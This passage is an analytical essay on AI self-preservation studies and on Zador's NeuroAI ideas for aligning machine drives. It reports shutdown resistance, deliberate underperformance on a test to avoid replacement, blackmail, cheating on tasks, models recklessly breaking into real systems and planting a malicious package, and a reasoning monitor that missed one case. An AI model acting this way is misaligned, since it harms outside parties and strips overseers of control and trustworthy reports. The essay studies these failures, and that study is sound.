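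Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around. The model complied in 7 percent of runs with no prior mention of shutdown, and in 84 percent when the prompt said to allow it. When the prompt also said that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when told that its developers would wipe it and install a newer model. The same wording removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

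Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that one model produced most of the problem behaviour once the instructions were clearer. These are good reasons not to infer a general will to survive, but they are less reassuring about whether designers would keep dangerous behaviour out, because designers would have to find the right wording before an agent met a situation they had not anticipated.

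In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations by running 15 models through 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own errors. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks. The agent learns what it would lose by taking the right step, then the person leaves the decision to it and says nothing more.

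The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 percent of the self-preservation cases, the step the person needed never happened. But the definition of self-preservation is broad enough to include an agent that protests and then complies, and one that hands the decision back. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 percent, but in 43 percent of its cases it had returned the decision to the human, which many employers would consider sensible.

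In the 12 scenarios built to compare permanent deletion with a restriction, self-preservation blocked the needed step in 24 percent of runs when the agent faced deletion and 12 percent when it faced a restriction. In another scenario, an agent deliberately did badly on a short knowledge test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no such consequence.

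A third method is to test for inconsistent judgement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing termination and once as its proposed replacement. A model with no bias should reach the same verdict both times. Most of the models trained to follow instructions favoured themselves in more than 40 percent of cases, especially when the newer system was less than 2 percent better. The roles may explain part of this, because the candidate's role was to argue for its own installation, and a person asked to argue each side in turn would also sound inconsistent.

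In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating means that evidence exists but has serious limits, not that the danger is improbable. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

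### Recklessness and cheating

Real incidents are less artificial than these tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models were taking security tests that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

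Anthropic first believed that the models had mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. After further analysis, it concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Nothing in these cases resembles a drive to dominate, but the models still harmed strangers over runs lasting 10 to 34 hours.

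The incidents also bear on LeCun's confidence in designers. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, but its testing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, but the isolation meant to contain them was missing by mistake.

His second machine did better, but not perfectly. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, would reliably have caught the behaviour. But a different AI monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. In 2019, LeCun had suggested that powerful AI could set the objectives of other powerful AI, much as one network judges another's output in some training methods. Bengio had warned that such judges tend to be biased.

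Smaller failures of the same kind are common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The low rate supports LeCun, because it shows that developers can largely prevent this behaviour on such tasks, but Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash despite its high rate, which supports Mallah. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so company competence alone does not explain the difference.

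### Where the behaviour comes from

None of these studies was designed to test Zador's claim about evolution. A direct test would need a capable system that had learned nothing from humans, in a situation where staying on served no other goal. The language models in these studies had all learned from human writing, and most had a task that shutdown would interrupt. What the results imply for his claim therefore depends on what caused the behaviour.

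Pursuit of the task explains much of the resistance to shutdown. In the DeepMind study, all three models complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers, as LeCun had predicted for a robot that has delivered its coffee. Zhang and colleagues found that a coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory showed self-preservation in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents were also at least as likely to resist a budget cut that would remove an ordinary tool as one that would remove themselves. If this explanation is right, Zador was correct that these systems need no survival instinct, but the conclusion he drew from its absence fails for the reason Russell gave.

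In the discussion below the DeepMind post, a commenter and one of the researchers disagreed about how far that reasoning extends. The commenter argued that the models had inferred that avoiding shutdown was useful but had given explicit instructions more weight. He expected the tendency toward avoiding shutdown to grow as developers train models on longer tasks. The researcher replied that the test showed only narrow instrumental reasoning, in which shutdown would interrupt this particular task, and gave no evidence of a general habit of self-preservation.

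The task doesn't explain every case of self-preservation that Zhang and colleagues recorded. Agents cited their own fate in 37 percent of cases, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. Stated reasons can be misleading, but these changed with the circumstances. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of all runs in which they preserved themselves and cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 percent. An agent might still value its survival for the sake of future tasks. It might also be imitating what people write about death or about machines.

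Anthropic believes the blackmail was imitation. *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* (Gulf News) quotes the company as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the researchers singled out science fiction. Zador and LeCun had treated the Terminator as a projection of human motives onto machines. If Anthropic is right, a model can learn from such text to behave as if it had those motives.

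The 2019 essay did not consider that evolved human motives could enter AI through text, like the values in Heylighen's account. Zador and LeCun allowed that people could give a machine a drive to dominate, and training it to imitate human text would let them do so unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent with tools can do real harm even if it is only playing a character with a survival instinct.

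The evidence for imitation is indirect, because Anthropic inferred the source of the behaviour and then changed the behaviour with other training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so. The most effective training taught the models why such behaviour is wrong. LeCun had this kind of correction in mind, but it does not cover every failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other failures in leading models from the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

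Unclear instructions are the explanation most favourable to Zador, because they require no motive for survival, learned or instrumental. Clearer wording, the easy remedy this explanation suggests, did not work equally well on every model. In Anthropic's incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems were within the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it had no authorization, whereas more evidence that the systems were real did little to restrain Mythos 5. Google DeepMind describes the danger as accidental harm, which neither the user nor the model intends. Russell had described the coffee robot similarly, as a machine without hatred or any desire for power.

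## Zador's research on evolved drives as a model for alignment

Zador conceded in 2019 that alignment was unsolved, and he has since looked to animal brains for ideas for solving it. This work is part of *NeuroAI*, research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to model the brain. In a 2023 position paper, *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, he, Bengio, LeCun and others argued that AI researchers should study brains, although some of them had disagreed about Russell's robot.

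### Innate behaviour and the genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, published five weeks before the Scientific American essay, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

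He attributed this to how little time an animal has to master the "four Fs": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. Other things being equal, a species that starts life at 98 percent of its adult performance will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. This is the biological basis for the essay's claim that natural selection wired animals' goals into them.

But a genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections among the cortex's 10¹⁰ neurons would need at least 10¹⁵. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and concludes that the genome must carry a compressed set of wiring rules. He and his colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024).

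The researchers gave every neuron in a large network a label made of 0s and 1s. A much smaller network, which represents the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and predicts the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, restarted the large network from those predictions, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the large network did the task with the predicted weights alone, like a newborn animal relying on its innate wiring.

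The large network for recognizing handwritten digits had about 600,000 weights and reached 98 percent accuracy after ordinary training. With 322-fold compression it started at 94 percent, and with 1,038-fold compression at 79 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the network started at 76 percent with 92-fold compression, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained network.

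The compressed networks mostly gained a head start and did not go on to learn any faster. A network that started with the rules for digits was slightly slower than an untrained one at learning to recognize clothing. For alignment, the experiments show that a short recipe can encode a skill. They involved no competing drives, so they don't show whether a short recipe can also encode a sensible balance among drives.

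### Hunger and the predator

Zador gave his fullest account of that balance in a podcast interview, which Middlebrooks (2024) published as *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*. He used "alignment" to mean coordinating the many objectives within an animal or a machine, so a machine could be aligned in his sense and still have objectives that people don't want.

AI designers who want a system to pursue two objectives, he said, usually just add them together with fixed weights:

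total score = λ₁O₁ + λ₂O₂

Zador called this a "very impoverished" way of representing objectives, and brittle in practice. An invented example shows why. An animal can keep eating or flee. O₁ is the value of the meal, O₂ is minus the chance that a predator catches the animal, and fleeing scores 0. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, eating scores

(value of the meal) − 10 × (chance of capture).

Suppose the meal is worth 2. If the predator is far away and the chance of capture is 5 percent, eating scores 1.5, so the animal eats. If the predator comes close and the chance rises to 80 percent, eating scores −6, so the animal flees. But the same meal might be worth 9 to a starving animal. Eating then scores 1 even with the predator close, so the animal keeps eating.

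Raising λ₂ to 12 corrects this mistake only until the animal finds a meal worth 15. Raising λ₂ to 100 corrects the mistake in both cases, but the moderately hungry animal then abandons its food because of the distant predator and may eventually starve.

The coffee robot has the same weakness, because its penalty for harming someone is one term in such a sum. A penalty worth one cup restrains it on a single errand, but not when it fetches coffee every morning and has about 50 cups to gain. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a general version for an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the weight on the task is fixed and positive, the agent's probability of choosing the task approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even where people never reward that choice.

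In the animal example, part of the problem is that the sum counts the meal in full even if the animal dies eating it. If the meal counts only when the animal survives, the starving animal's score for eating falls from 1 to about −6 and it flees, while the moderately hungry one still ignores the distant predator. A single formula can therefore switch priorities if its author knows how the objectives interact, so Zador's criticism applies more to fixed weights than to single scores. Brennan and colleagues cite a dispute on this point. David Silver and others hold that a single reward can be a sufficient basis for intelligence, while Peter Vamplew and others reply that writing down that reward may require knowing the right trade-offs in advance.

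Animals handle such conflicts routinely. Zador said hunger may come first for a while, but an animal about to be eaten should put it on hold, and mating often waits until the other three needs are met. Each of these objectives breaks down into smaller ones, and social animals have social objectives as compelling as hunger. He thinks biology has some architecture that lets evolution add a new objective that works properly with the old ones. He doesn't think anyone knows how that architecture works, in brains or in machines, and he expects researchers to find out how hard the problem is only when they try to build agents with many objectives.

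### Dishes, ants and lava

Middlebrooks asked why anyone would want a machine in which a dozen or more evolved objectives compete. Zador answered that he wants a robot that washes his dishes, but also doesn't step on him and does something appropriate if the house catches fire. *A critique of pure learning* had used loading a dishwasher as an example of a skill that machines lacked. By 2024, Zador was asking what other objectives a robot with that skill would need.

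Zador cares about the "computational framework" for weighing objectives against one another, whatever the objectives are, and does not want the robot to have an animal's objectives. Survival ranks high for most humans, but an ant readily sacrifices itself for its colony, though it would rather not die if nothing else were at stake. Zador attributed this to the ants being clones. Workers in most ant species are close relatives rather than clones, but his point still holds, because evolution has produced an animal that puts its own survival well below another objective.

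A robot also needs some self-preservation, if only to avoid wandering into a lava pit, so Zador now wants designers to give it a modest survival instinct. This changes the emphasis of the 2019 essay, in which AI was safe partly because nobody had given it one. The instinct need not make the robot resist its owner, because designers could have it avoid physical damage without treating being switched off as damage. They would still have to get that distinction right, and a fixed weight on avoiding damage could fail as the weight on hunger did.

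Zador mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank not harming people first, obeying them second and self-preservation third, but he thought robots might need something richer. Under a strict ranking, no amount of coffee could outweigh a human life, but the dishwashing robot could also never carry a knife past its owner, because the risk of harm is never exactly zero.

### Cooperation and domestication

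The same month, Zador and others proposed a broader programme in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024). They observe that humans evolved to cooperate and to live in societies that discourage harmful acts. They think evolution did this by building strong constraints on behaviour into the brain. If neuroscientists can work out what these constraints are and how the brain implements them, engineers may be able to build them into AI.

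Two of the proposals that Mineault and colleagues review concern drives directly. One is to train AI systems through an "evolutionary curriculum", a series of challenges like those animals faced as they evolved, in the hope that the systems will develop similar safeguards. The other is to infer the objectives that the brain optimizes, partly through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals they review as embryonic, often found only in white papers and blog posts.

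Zador returned to the subject in a short statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, January 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop. He wrote that social species cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, that humans have harnessed those instincts through domestication, and that this could inspire ways to align AI. A December 2026 search of news, the web and research papers found no later statement by him on AI takeover.

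In 2019, Zador used elephants and orangutans to argue that AI lacks the motive for dominance that some animals evolved. The later work draws on animals for the social instincts that AI may need. The two positions are compatible, since a machine without evolved drives has neither the aggression nor the restraint. But the second makes the first less reassuring, because if animals' good behaviour depends on social instincts, a machine that didn't evolve by natural selection won't automatically behave well.

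This also complicates the comparison with domestication, which Boudry and Friederich use to describe how people already select AI systems. The ancestors of dogs were social animals before anyone bred them, so breeders had instincts to work with. In Zador's version, AI developers would first have to supply such instincts, unless language models have already absorbed them from human writing.

Brennan and colleagues model mathematically how selection could shape such a balance. In their model, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between the task and the rule of conduct, and copies that make the unrewarded choice leave no successors. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent. If all copies always pursue the task, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. The line grows fastest in the long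 run when 80 percent of the copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68 percent of the time. A balance that is good for the line can therefore be bad for the individual, as with the ant.

The best mix depends entirely on what the environment rewards. Where people never reward breaking a rule, selection favours agents that never break it, but agents would learn bad conduct just as effectively in a badly designed environment. Agents can also lose what they have learned if developers later train them on the task alone, although longer experience takes longer to undo. A built-in prohibition does not wear off, but experience cannot correct it if it is mistaken.

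### Could unwanted drives come too?

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these flaws in AI. They propose copying the capacity for cooperation and leaving out the rest. This assumes that cooperation can be separated from the flaws. But if humans became cooperative partly because cooperative groups won fights against other groups, loyalty and hostility may share some of the same brain mechanisms.

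Zador's distinction between framework and content is a better answer, because it would let engineers copy how animals weigh objectives without copying what they want. The ant example supports his argument, since it shows that evolution can lower the priority of survival. But the way animals weigh objectives also evolved to serve reproduction. Animals of many species take greater risks to feed when they are close to starving, which makes sense for them. A machine with the same rule might become more reckless as it came closer to failing its task, when its designers would want it to become more cautious.

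Even a good method of balancing objectives does not remove instrumental goals. Like the coffee robot, the dishwashing robot has to be on to do its work, and each added objective may give it another reason to stay on. An objective of accepting shutdown could outweigh the others, but the designers would have to include it, so the robot's safety still depends on which objectives it is given.

Other researchers are less wary of the content. In his statement for the workshop report, the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia recommends building systems around "prime directives, such as preserving a system’s identity and organization". This is close to deliberately giving a machine a survival instinct, the exception Zador and LeCun had allowed for. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes an internal drive for AI agents, modelled on organisms, that would determine what they keep pursuing. Alignment would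 then require the drive's signals to correspond to outcomes that benefit the user, which the paper's experiment does not test.

In the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Shihab Shamma expects AI systems to become ethically difficult to turn off as they come to resemble people in form and apparent feeling. An off switch could then fail because people are reluctant to use it, even if the machine does not resist.

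Zador also argues for imitating brains because of the kind of mistakes machines make. Even if self-driving cars made fewer errors than people, he told Middlebrooks, the public would not accept one that occasionally ran down a child whom any driver would have seen. He concluded that such systems should work as much like people as possible, so that their errors are human ones. Familiar errors are easier to anticipate, which helps anyone supervising a machine. But human errors include cruelty and grabs for power, which are hard to prevent even though they are familiar.

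### Doubts about NeuroAI

All this depends on AI researchers still having something useful to learn from brains, and Zador's record on that question is mixed. He told Middlebrooks that until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model would be any good without *grounding*, a connection between its words and the physical world. He had argued about it with people at DeepMind and Google who were already using such models. "Yes, I was wrong", he said. For a while he took comfort in the fact that GPT-3.5 couldn't explain the problem with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 answered the question at length.

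He also described transformers, the networks behind these models, as almost a counterexample to NeuroAI, because they so little resemble anything he expects to find in a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* goes further and predicts that the two fields will keep diverging. It points out that transformers have no internal sense of time, so ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before answering a question without running a separate program.

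Work from October 2026 is slightly more encouraging. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis by Renato Duarte, finds a real and growing but narrow link between the fields. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI and supplies classical concepts in return. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, also traces how the fields grew apart. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term. Sam Gershman, a neuroscientist quoted in *The promise of NeuroAI*, thinks ideas usually travel from engineers to neuroscientists because engineers are paid to solve the problem rather than explain the brain.

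Zador guessed that fewer than 1 percent of researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had any interest in what neuroscience could do for AI. He thought the 2023 position paper met little opposition because people who considered the research a waste of time ignored it.

Zador's mistake about grounding concerned what language models can do, so he could still be right about objectives. But the mistake is a reason not to assume that engineers will need the brain's solution. They can already set trade-offs through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Nobody has to choose a λ for every value that people care about. Zador's description of designers adding up terms by hand therefore fits robots better than chatbots, although learned preferences can also be wrong.

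A common objection is that engineers do not build planes by studying birds. Zador replies that a 747 can do things no bird can, but that AI researchers want the equivalent of a machine that swoops down and catches a fish, and for that they should look closely at birds. The reply works well for skills such as walking or washing dishes, but less well for motives, since even Zador wants a robot's motives to differ from an animal's.
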